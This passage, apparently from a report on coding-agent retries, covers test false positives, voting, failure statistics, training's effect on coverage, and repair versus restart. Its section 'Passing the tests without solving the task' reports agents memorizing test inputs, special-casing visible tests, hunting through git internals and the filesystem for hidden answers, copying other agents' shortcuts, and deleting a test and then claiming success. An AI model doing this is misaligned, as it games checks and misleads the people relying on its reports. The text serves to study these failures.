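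Later evidence from much longer jobs supports this. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to build, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The written specification required everything that both sets of tests checked.

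Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. With Claude Code, the share of hidden tests passed was 43 to 48 percentage points lower than the share of visible tests passed. Weaker models had larger gaps, and the gaps tended to grow with program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More rounds of work did not reliably close the gap. For Codex, the gap was largest when the harness kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests.

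Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", which means getting a good score without meeting the real goal. One agent clearly did this, since its "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. But as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to show that a model gamed the tests. The model may have made a mistake in connecting the features, which also leaves the programmer with code that passes its tests but doesn't work.

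### Why voting stalls

When there is no verifier, a common substitute is to make many attempts and keep the most frequent answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time. If its wrong answers are scattered, with none above 10%, a vote among many attempts almost always picks the right answer. If it gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among 1,000 attempts almost always picks that wrong answer, so voting is less accurate than a single attempt.

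Bay and Yearick had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct attempt each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. With more attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose to 88%, while the accuracy of voting reached 45% after about 64 attempts and then hardly changed. So on more than two fifths of the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once but the vote selected a wrong one.

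Voting still did much better than a single attempt. More than half of the problems it solved were ones the model got right less than half the time. The correct answer still received the most votes on those problems because the wrong votes were split among different answers.

The model is small and dates from 2024, so the 45% doesn't show what current agents can do. Even in Bay and Yearick's data, the gap was much smaller for stronger models on easier problems. On grade-school mathematics, voting reached 87% with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and 97% with a 70-billion-parameter one, while coverage was about 100% for both. The experiment also tested short answers rather than programs. But voting plateaus for any model, because extra votes only make the model's most common answer win more reliably.

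Voting is harder to use for code, since two correct programs rarely have the same text. A harness can run all the candidates on the same inputs and compare their results, but if ten ports of a calendar module all make the same leap-year mistake, their results will still match.

### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

Even tests that experts have checked can be poor verifiers. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit covering 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws.

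In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function by a name that wasn't in the task description, so any fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't include. One task described a single fault in a mathematics function, but its tests checked for three.

The audited tasks were selected because they were hard for a model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the audit still found flaws in 82 tasks, which is at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% were flawed.

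OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce original fixes or details of task descriptions. In one case, the tests required an `edit_only` setting that the task did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. A model that remembers the expected answer can therefore pass a faulty test that a better programmer without that knowledge would fail.

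OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, but others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers considered insufficient checking the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while an audit by agents put the figure at 4.1%. The best score on the public tasks had risen to 80.3%. If 30% of those tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

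### Code that maintainers would merge

Code can pass good tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. In a study of SWE-bench Verified, four maintainers from three of its projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. That adjustment was large because they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged.

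Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so they were not strictly false positives. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's experiments on this problem as a reason for its benchmark, which grades whether a maintainer would merge a change. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and divided the requirements into blockers, which would stop a merge, and less serious quality requirements. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many requirements it meets and how important they are.

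The grading combines several verifiers. Ordinary tests check behavior, and a model judges readability and design. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the fault. Software also checks whether the agent changed unrelated files. When a correct solution uses different names from those the tests expect, a model adapts the tests to fit. This avoids rejecting correct solutions over naming, the kind of error OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

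The maintainers also tested their grading by writing deliberately wrong solutions to see whether any would pass, and correct but unusual ones to see whether any would fail. Lu and colleagues report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers, many of which check for thoroughness. If a request describes a fault in one part of the code and a similar part has the same fault, the agent should fix both.

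| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% |

The top four scores appear in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and the other two in Cognition's announcement. A score of 49.1% means at least 49.1% of the model's changes cleared every blocker, because no change can score above 100%. The remaining changes could still be useful drafts for a person to finish.

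The results are also a reason to be cautious about replacing an expensive model with many attempts by a cheap one. Repeated attempts with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were the better value on CWE-bench, but there hidden tests identified the successful attempts. On FrontierCode 2.0, DeepSeek scored less than half as high as Opus 5.5. A programmer using it would have more unacceptable changes to filter out, many with faults that ordinary tests would miss.

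### Passing the tests without solving the task

Some false positives are accidents, but agents also look for ways to pass without doing the work. In a mild form of this, they write code that fits the visible tests too closely. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent working on a date library that noticed which settings the tests used and wrote a special case for them. The code may be wrong for other settings.

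Some agents go further and look for the answer itself. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the answers from an environment and gave models programming problems to solve there. Nearly every model searched for the answers anyway. They looked through the project's history for the official fix, then through the version control system's internal files, and finally across the whole computer for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. If agents also find shortcuts that work on other hard tasks, f will be highest where p is lowest, which is the worst combination in the formula.

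Instructions not to cheat reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the challenge honestly only 26.1% of the time, so about a fifth of the attempts that didn't solve the challenge honestly still passed. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under the anti-cheating prompts. Models pass these challenges by finding a hidden piece of text, so cheating may be easier there than in ordinary programming.

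Agents can also pick up shortcuts from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), by Sumer Vaid, used programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited workarounds and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In one experiment, 94% of the agents that had seen another agent's accepted shortcut broke the rules, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026). Results varied greatly by model, and Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 of its trials after seeing a shortcut. Most of the experiments planted the first violation, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. If agents share notes between attempts, one shortcut wrongly accepted as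 correct could lead to many more.

Serious cases are much rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one, an agent asked to convert a set of tests deleted one it couldn't convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. The rate is probably lower than in the experiments because most everyday tasks are feasible, whereas the experiments used very hard or impossible ones. Newer models may also behave better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

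### Adding a second check

A second verifier can make accepted work much more reliable. If 5% of wrong attempts pass the tests and a reviewer accepts a fifth of those, only 1% of wrong attempts pass both checks. When each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, adding the reviewer raises the chance that an accepted solution is correct from 17% to 50%, provided the tests and the reviewer both accept every correct solution.

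A second check helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. If an agent misunderstands a request and writes both the code and the tests, both will probably contain the same misunderstanding. A judge built on the same model may repeat it too. Tests that a person writes from the original request, and keeps where the agent can't read or change them, are more likely to catch the mistake.

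A harness can also continue until several attempts have passed, then run them all on new inputs. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong or the request was ambiguous. A person can then examine that case instead of reading both programs in full.

Before relying on retries, a programmer can estimate f by writing wrong solutions on purpose and counting how many pass the tests. A small trial isn't enough for very hard tasks. Even if the tests catch all of 100 representative wrong solutions, f could still be as high as 3%. If each attempt at a task had a 1% chance of success, only about a quarter of accepted solutions would then be correct.

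## Why a task that fails several times usually keeps failing

An agent that solves 30% of tasks on its first attempt has less than a 30% chance on a task it has already failed five times, because the failures are evidence that this task is unusually hard for it. It may have no chance at all, for instance because it lacks a necessary fact or because the tests reject correct solutions.

### What five failures show

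Suppose the success rates of a programmer's tasks follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.3 and β = 0.7. The average rate is 30%, but on about a third of the tasks it is below 5%. After m failures in a row on one task, the plausible rates for that task follow a Beta distribution with β + m in place of β, so its expected success rate is:

α / (α + β + m)

After five failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.3/6, or 5%. The agent is as capable as before, but it usually solves easy tasks within five attempts, so a task that is still unsolved is probably hard. The chance of at least one success in the next five attempts is 18%, compared with 83% if every attempt at every task had a 30% chance of success.

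Suppose that 20% of tasks are impossible for the agent and that its success rates on the other 80% follow the same Beta distribution. If the agent tries each of 1,000 tasks five times, it fails every attempt on all 200 impossible tasks and on about 373 of the other 800. A task with five failures therefore has a 35% chance (200 out of 573) of being impossible, and the chance of at least one success in the next five attempts drops to about 12%.

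| Failures so far | Expected success rate | Success in the next five attempts | Chance that the task is impossible, if 20% of all tasks are | Success in the next five in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 53% | 20% | 43% |
| 1 | 15% | 37% | 26% | 27% |
| 5 | 5% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 11% | 40% | 7% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 6% | 44% | 4% |

The chance that the task is impossible rises slowly with repeated failures. By the tenth failure, most solvable tasks that are still unsolved fail on nearly every attempt, so another failure is only weak evidence that a task is impossible.

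Real agents behave much like the example. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An agent built on the open-weight model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks with one attempt and 52.9% with five. So when its first attempt failed, at least one of the next four succeeded only 28% of the time. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, that rate would have been 81%. For a stronger agent, built on Devstral 2, the actual rate was 35%, and the rate with equal chances would have been 98%.

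The inference depends on knowing how often the agent succeeds on similar tasks. Five failures alone rule out very little, because a task with a 45% success rate still fails five times in a row about 5% of the time. Even in the Beta example, if no tasks are impossible, another 100 attempts would produce at least one success 59% of the time.

### How many tasks an agent never solves

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows how the estimated share of tasks an agent never solves shrinks as the agent makes more runs. A small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified versions of the agent then ran eight more times on each of those 83 tasks and solved seven of them at least once, succeeding in ten of 664 runs. The paper attributes these successes to the additional runs, not the modifications. That left 76 of the 128 tasks (59%) unsolved, and more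 runs would probably have reduced the number further.

Most benchmarks allow far fewer attempts, so failures on them are even weaker evidence that a task is impossible. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on the logic of computer games, three recent agents each left between 37% and 51% of the tasks unsolved after three attempts.

A task that one model never solves in a given harness may still be solvable with a different model or harness. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that on CWE-bench, Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed four times, and Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 failed four times.

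### How alike repeated attempts are

Bay and Yearick's results suggest that one failed attempt doesn't cause the next to fail if both start fresh. Attempts at a hard task fail together because each has a low chance of success, much as several people may independently fall for the same trick question.

Attempts at the same task can look quite different. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to use different strategies. Agents vary less on simpler office-style jobs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared 1,140 runs on 19 tasks such as scheduling and looking up data. On a scale where 1 means identical, the choice and order of tools scored 0.87, and the settings agents gave those tools scored 0.69.

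An agent can take different steps on each attempt and still arrive at a similar wrong fix. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models attempt each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times. GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but on 19 tasks all five fixes failed, and these tasks accounted for 68% of its failed runs. Its commands varied widely from run to run, but on those 19 tasks its wrong fixes for the same task shared about 36% of their code elements, compared with 5% for fixes to unrelated tasks.

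Mehta concludes that the agent writes nearly the same wrong fix each time. Comparing the wording of the fixes somewhat overstates their similarity, because any two fixes for the same task tend to edit the same code. Better evidence is that, for most tasks, a model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five.

### Why every attempt goes wrong

Recent agents seldom fail because they can't write valid code. *RepoLaunch* (2026) found that endless cycles of faulty edits accounted for less than 4% of recent models' failures, down from 23.4% for GPT-4 in an earlier study. In *SWE-Compass* (2025), gaps in technical knowledge caused only 5 to 8% of failures, while agents misread the requirements in 30 to 34% and produced incomplete or damaging solutions in 29 to 42%. *SWE-EVO* (2025), in which agents carry out the changes in a program's release notes, attributes more than 60% of GPT-5's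 failures to misread instructions. These classifications describe single runs, so they don't show which failures another attempt would fix, and some rely on a model to choose the labels.

The missing knowledge is often specific to a project. Suppose a company's billing service takes amounts in cents, but this isn't recorded in the code or documentation. An agent that assumes dollars will produce the same wrong invoices in every attempt. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that don't know a project's test command, working folder or configuration, so their checks fail repeatedly. An agent may find the right test command by trying again, since there are only a few common ones, but it won't guess a password that way.

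With **a mistaken diagnosis**, the agent has the information it needs but draws the wrong conclusion. One of Mehta's tasks was to fix Astropy, an astronomy library that silently converted a certain kind of data when a user added it to a table. The correct fix removed the four lines that did the conversion. In all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead kept the conversion and added a warning that it would change in future, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps.

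Mehta told the models to explain the fault and their plan before editing, but this did not help. Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46%. When GPT-5 was told to write a failing test first, its success rate stayed at 44%, although the number of tasks on which every fix failed dropped from 19 to 16.

**An ambiguous or wrong specification** can make a reasonable solution fail. If a programmer asks for a count of active users but means paying customers, an agent may count everyone who logged in that month. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), agents worked with a simulated user, and a model labeled the causes of 287 failed runs. About 14% of the labels were misinterpretations or bad assumptions, and another 12% were requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, which an agent could meet only by luck.

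A request can also be based on a false belief. Mehta gave agents a report of a fault that someone had already fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. All four models edited the already correct code, in 60% to 90% of runs. Retrying such a task mostly produces more unnecessary changes.

**A broken test** rejects correct work. The paper on cost-inefficient behavior describes a task in which the agent was asked to remove a behavior that an old test still required. An agent that isn't allowed to change the tests can't satisfy both the request and the test. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) found benchmark tasks with a test file that Linux could not import, and tests that worked only if an earlier test had added rows to a database.

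A task sometimes keeps failing because of the computer that runs the tests. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) repeated 11,574 test runs on a second computer and got the same result 99.5% of the time. But seven fixes for one task in Django, a web framework, passed all 42 runs on the first computer and failed all 42 on the second because of database errors. An agent working on the second computer could have written a correct fix every time and never passed. A long series of failures is a good reason to check the test, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also suggests.

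**A missing tool or permission** stops every attempt at the same point. An agent without internet access can't install a library that isn't already on the machine, however well it writes code. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit on searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first look up the director and then search for that person. An agent allowed only one search per attempt can't do both in any attempt, though it could still answer from memory.

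There is little data on how often missing access causes failures. The tool categories in SWE-Compass and *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) mainly count agents that misused the tools they had. RepoLaunch has a more relevant category, for agents that wrote a test to reproduce a fault but could not run the project.

When **the chain is too long**, the agent can do each part but rarely gets all of them right in one run. If a job has 50 requirements and the agent meets each with 90% probability, independently of the others, it needs about 450 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one complete success. With ten requirements, it would need six attempts.

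*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) tested coding agents on 43 jobs in large company codebases. Over three runs, an agent using Qwen3.7-Max met 68.4% of the individual requirements at least once, but there were only 9.3% of jobs where it met every requirement in the same run. Fresh attempts can't combine the parts that different runs got right. An early fault can also spoil everything built on it. In *SaaSBench* (2026), where agents build business software in layers, 63.5% of the units examined ended with software that was unstable or would not run.

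| Cause | More fresh attempts may succeed if | They will keep failing if |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | A plausible guess is right | The fact is private or arbitrary |
| Mistaken diagnosis | The model sometimes reaches the right one | It always reaches the same wrong one |
| Ambiguous or wrong specification | One natural reading is the intended one | The request omits or contradicts a requirement |
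| Broken test | The test fails only some of the time | No correct solution can pass |
| Missing tool or permission | Another permitted method works | Every method needs the missing access |
| Chain too long | Complete runs are rare but affordable | A complete run is too unlikely to pay for |

A programmer can't tell from five failures alone what caused them. Trying other models may help narrow down the cause. In Mehta's study, every model failed eight of the 50 tasks in every run, so the cause could be the tasks or their tests as well as the models. On another task, the model was clearly at fault, because Gemini 3.1 Pro spent all five runs rereading files until it reached the 250-step limit, while Claude and GPT-5 solved the task every time.

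### When persistence pays

Continuing after five failures can make sense if attempts are cheap. At the average costs on CWE-bench, 100 more attempts would cost at most $4 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $185 with Opus 5.5. In the Beta example, those attempts would have a 59% chance of producing at least one success, or 38% if a fifth of all tasks were impossible.

The verifier also has to reject wrong solutions reliably. If the tests accept 1% of wrong solutions, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts at an impossible task will pass.

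*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a small model that scanned the same version of Pillow, an image-processing library, for security flaws ten times. A typical scan reported one of five known flaws, while the ten together reported four. Each scan also produced between 125 and 147 findings, so repeated scanning is useful only if someone can separate the real flaws from the rest without much work. Later scans added less, since five scans had already found about 86% of everything the ten reported.

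### Whether training narrows what many attempts can reach

Developers train coding models partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts many problems, software checks the results, and training makes the outputs that passed more likely. This raises success on the first attempt, but it may also stop the model from occasionally trying unusual approaches.

Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 80% and lowers the second to zero, so average pass@1 rises from 6% to 40%. With 256 attempts, however, the original model would almost always solve both problems, while the trained one would solve only the first.

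Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual problems in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they were trained from overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems with 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add new ones. They left open whether training on longer interactions with tools would do more.

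One reply was that base models were getting credit for lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a mathematics answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and the trained model then led at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Lucky guesses don't explain the programming results, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) suggests that the prompt format may account for some of the trained model's gains. It found similar gains when the format discouraged the base model from reasoning at length, but coverage with 256 attempts hardly changed when both models used the format that allowed long reasoning.

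The crossings that Yue and colleagues saw are also less certain than they look. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tested nine public models against their base models, and only one crossing met the statistical standard, and only narrowly. Limits on answer length distorted some comparisons. With an 8,000-token limit, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, and its trained version in 12.2%. When Yang raised the limit to 32,000 and used new problems, two small trained models did fall behind their base model, between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two larger ones showed no clear loss. In a separate experiment, Yang trained one base model in four ways, and all four versions fell behind it at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

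Where the loss was real, it came from a few problems. Training made most hard problems easier, but on 2 to 3% of those that the base model could solve, the trained model gave the same wrong answer almost every time. It still failed on most of these problems when it was given up to 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning to start from. On two competition problems, the base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts, while a trained version solved one 105 times and the other not at all.

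Several papers examine how training causes these losses. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, 2025) found that learning to solve some problems lowers the chance of solving others, and that training favors problems the model already does well on. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps when a model's most common answer is right and does harm when the right answer is rare. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to training for too long. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but more went from solved to unsolved. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256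 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Training can add abilities even when it reduces the total number of problems a model can solve. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with a standard method lost 6.3% of the problems that its base model could solve and gained 5.4%. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a clearer gain for a model that reads images. The base model never solved mazes with two turns in up to 512 attempts, and after training it solved about 10% of them. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that training at first narrows the range of problems a model can solve, then widens it if training continues. But longer training doesn't always have that effect. On a task in *The Invisible Leash* (2025), a model with prolonged training solved 28% of the problems in one attempt, against 4% for its base model. With 1,024 attempts,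 the base model solved 40% and the trained model solved 30%.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training the same base model could raise or lower coverage. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised coverage with 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On competitive programming, coverage rose or fell depending on whether the training included code. The trained model also used fewer approaches per problem, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24. On one programming problem, the base model tried three approaches in 16 attempts, while the trained model used binary search every time. On another, the trained model often used a binary search that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts.

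The evidence on agents that use tools is thinner. Zhai and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters to search for information. On 100 questions that needed one search to build on another, the number it could solve within 64 attempts rose from 77 to 81 after training. It gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. The share of mathematics problems it could solve with repeated attempts did not change.

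Most of these experiments used small models and short problems, so they can't show how much training has reduced the coverage of an agent like Opus 5.5. The trained models usually did better within the five or ten attempts a programmer might normally pay for. The exceptions are tasks on which training has made the model repeat one wrong answer, so that even thousands of attempts may not produce a different one.

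## When to continue, restart or change the approach

After a failed attempt, a programmer can have the agent repair its work using the error messages or start again from the original files. The programmer can also change something first, such as the model, the plan, the information the agent has, its tools or the tests. In the calendar port that ran out of steps with 38 of 40 tests passing, repair would keep the parts that work, and a restart would get rid of a bad design. But if the last two tests depend on a rule the agent hasn't been told, it will probably need that rule before either option works.

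### What a retry gains from the failure

An error message can supply information that a fresh attempt would have to guess. If a test expects a date as 2026-12-05 and the program prints 05/12/2026, the message shows both formats. An agent that continues with that message will almost certainly fix the date, while one that starts again without it could easily choose the wrong format again.

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a repair agent on 75 real faults in Python projects. The agent, which used GPT-5.4 mini, made six attempts at each fault, and 181 attempts failed. It then retried each failure five times from the original files, with different information about what had gone wrong.

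| What the retry received | Failures fixed | Fixes that failed other tests in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.8% | 3 of 54 |
| A shortened record of the failed attempt | 39.2% | 11 of 71 |
| A lesson the model wrote from that record | 37.2% | 3 of 67 |
| A list of failing tests, errors and changed files | 35.4% | 9 of 64 |
| The lesson and the list | 39.8% | 16 of 72 |

Retries did better with every kind of information than with none, but no difference was statistically significant. Much of the apparent gain came from agents giving up less often. Without information, 31% of retries ended before the agent had changed any code, compared with 14% of those with the record. Among retries that changed the right file, the success rates were nearly the same, at 44% and 46%. The harness allowed only eight responses per attempt, so agents allowed more might give up less often even without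 information.

The right-hand column is a reason for caution, because agents that had seen the earlier test results more often produced fixes that failed other tests. When Ye and colleagues counted only fixes that passed the full test suite, the gain from the record dropped from 9.4 percentage points to 5.0, while the gain from the lesson stayed at 7.2. These counts are small, but running the full suite after a repair is an easy precaution.

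In 63 of the 181 cases, all five retries failed. Another record of the same kind of failure is unlikely to help much in those cases.

### When failed work gets in the way

Failed code in the context can also make a retry worse. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave small models up to eight retries on 378 short Python problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of them when each retry started fresh, but only 68.8% when the prompt included its last failed program. Adding the actual test output to that prompt did not change the lower figure.

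When the models could see their failed program, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh retries. Adding solved examples from other problems had no measurable effect, so a longer prompt was probably not the cause.

The harm was smaller for stronger models. Showing the failed program to a model that solved 20% of the problems on its first try lowered its score by 13.8 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for a model that solved 71%. A stronger model's failed program is usually closer to a correct one, so staying near it does less harm. This fits the results for GPT-5.4 mini, which seemed to benefit from a record of its failures.

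Repairing code also has an advantage over restarting only if the agent keeps the parts that already work. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found that most models rewrote code instead of making the small change it needed, even when they could see the tests and error messages.

Repair is most promising when the failed work is nearly right. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 27 small programs for Huawei's AI chips that ran but gave slightly wrong numbers. One needed a three-line fix to round a running total at every step, as the reference program did. The paper's repair agent corrected 18 of the programs, while three fresh attempts at each program produced correct versions of 11. Repair fixed 11 programs that all three fresh attempts got wrong, but failed on four that a fresh attempt got right.

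The comparison favors repair in two ways. The generating system had already got the 27 programs wrong, so they were unusually hard for it. The repair agent also had a collection of known faults and fixes for these chips and did worse without it, so some of its advantage came from better information.

An agent may also give up when the problem would have been easy to fix. In tests of temporary tool failures described in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a model called Terra gave up in nine of the 15 runs where the file editor failed first, but in none of the 87 where the command line failed first. A harness can avoid this by retrying a failed tool before reporting the error to the model.

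### How quickly repair stops paying

Simple errors rarely need more than two repairs. *CIPHER* (Heuillet and Peddiraju, 2026) counted how often an agent had to fix its code before it would run. On the first try, 86.9% of steps ran for questions with definite answers and 59.7% for open-ended data analysis. By the second retry, at least 99% ran for both, so two retries had fixed more than 90% of the steps that first failed.

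Code that runs can still give the wrong answer. CIPHER's best setup correctly answered 82.5% of the questions with definite answers, but found only 51.9% of the expected findings in the open-ended ones. A limit of two or three retries is sensible for code that crashes, but it is little help in deciding how long to keep working on code that runs but gives wrong results.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, looked at correctness, using 18 mostly small models and the HumanEval problems. They described the value of each further repair with an exponential curve:

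E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems the model solves at first, t is the number of repairs, and λ is the rate of decline. At a typical λ of 0.77, each repair is about half as effective as the one before. Most of the models lost 60 to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three repairs.

The easy problems are fixed first, so later repairs would achieve less even if every one were equally skillful. A curve like this therefore doesn't prove that repair itself becomes less effective. Adnan and Kuhn's test of restarts is better evidence, because it kept the total at six attempts but cleared the history partway through. Restarting raised the share of problems solved from 72.6% to 82.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84.1% to 92.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. All nine models improved with at least one of the two restart times tested, though two did slightly worse with the other. These are old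 models and short problems, so the best time to restart a current agent could be quite different.

### More time or a new idea

An unfinished attempt may have a good plan and need more time, or it may have no workable plan at all. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, separate these cases by dividing a run into equal blocks of work. A model first has to discover a workable strategy and then carry it out. The chance of success within K blocks is:

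s(K) = p(1) × ε(K) + p(2) × ε(K − 1) + … + p(K) × ε(1)

Here p(k) is the chance that the model first finds a workable strategy in block k, and ε(j) is the chance that it can complete that strategy within j blocks, counting block k as the first.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a strategy in each block until it finds one. It then finishes within the same block half the time and always finishes by the end of the next. One run of two blocks succeeds 14.5% of the time, while at least one of two fresh one-block runs succeeds 9.8% of the time. If the first block fails, continuing for another block has a 10% chance of success, compared with 5% for restarting.

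If the model always finishes a strategy in the block where it finds it, continuing and restarting are equally good. If half its strategies would fail even with extra time, restarting is slightly better.

To measure execution separately from finding the right idea, Hasan and colleagues gave models a sketch, at most 25 words long, of a correct solution to each of 57 olympiad mathematics problems. With three runs per problem, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 proofs within one block of 200,000 output tokens and 168 within eight blocks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 within one block and 153 within eight, so it gained much more from a longer run once it had the right idea.

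They then used these measurements to decide whether to continue or restart for one more block. The table shows how many fewer solutions each policy produced in 171 runs than making the better choice for every problem would have.

| Model | Always continue | Always restart | Choose from measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
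| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

No fixed policy was best for every model, and the differences were small for every model except Muse. The experiment used proofs, not code, and each sketch required a known solution. A software team could try something similar with faults it has already fixed. If an agent usually finishes quickly when given the right diagnosis, an attempt that is still unfinished after a long time is probably based on the wrong one.

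### Changing the model, the information or the harness

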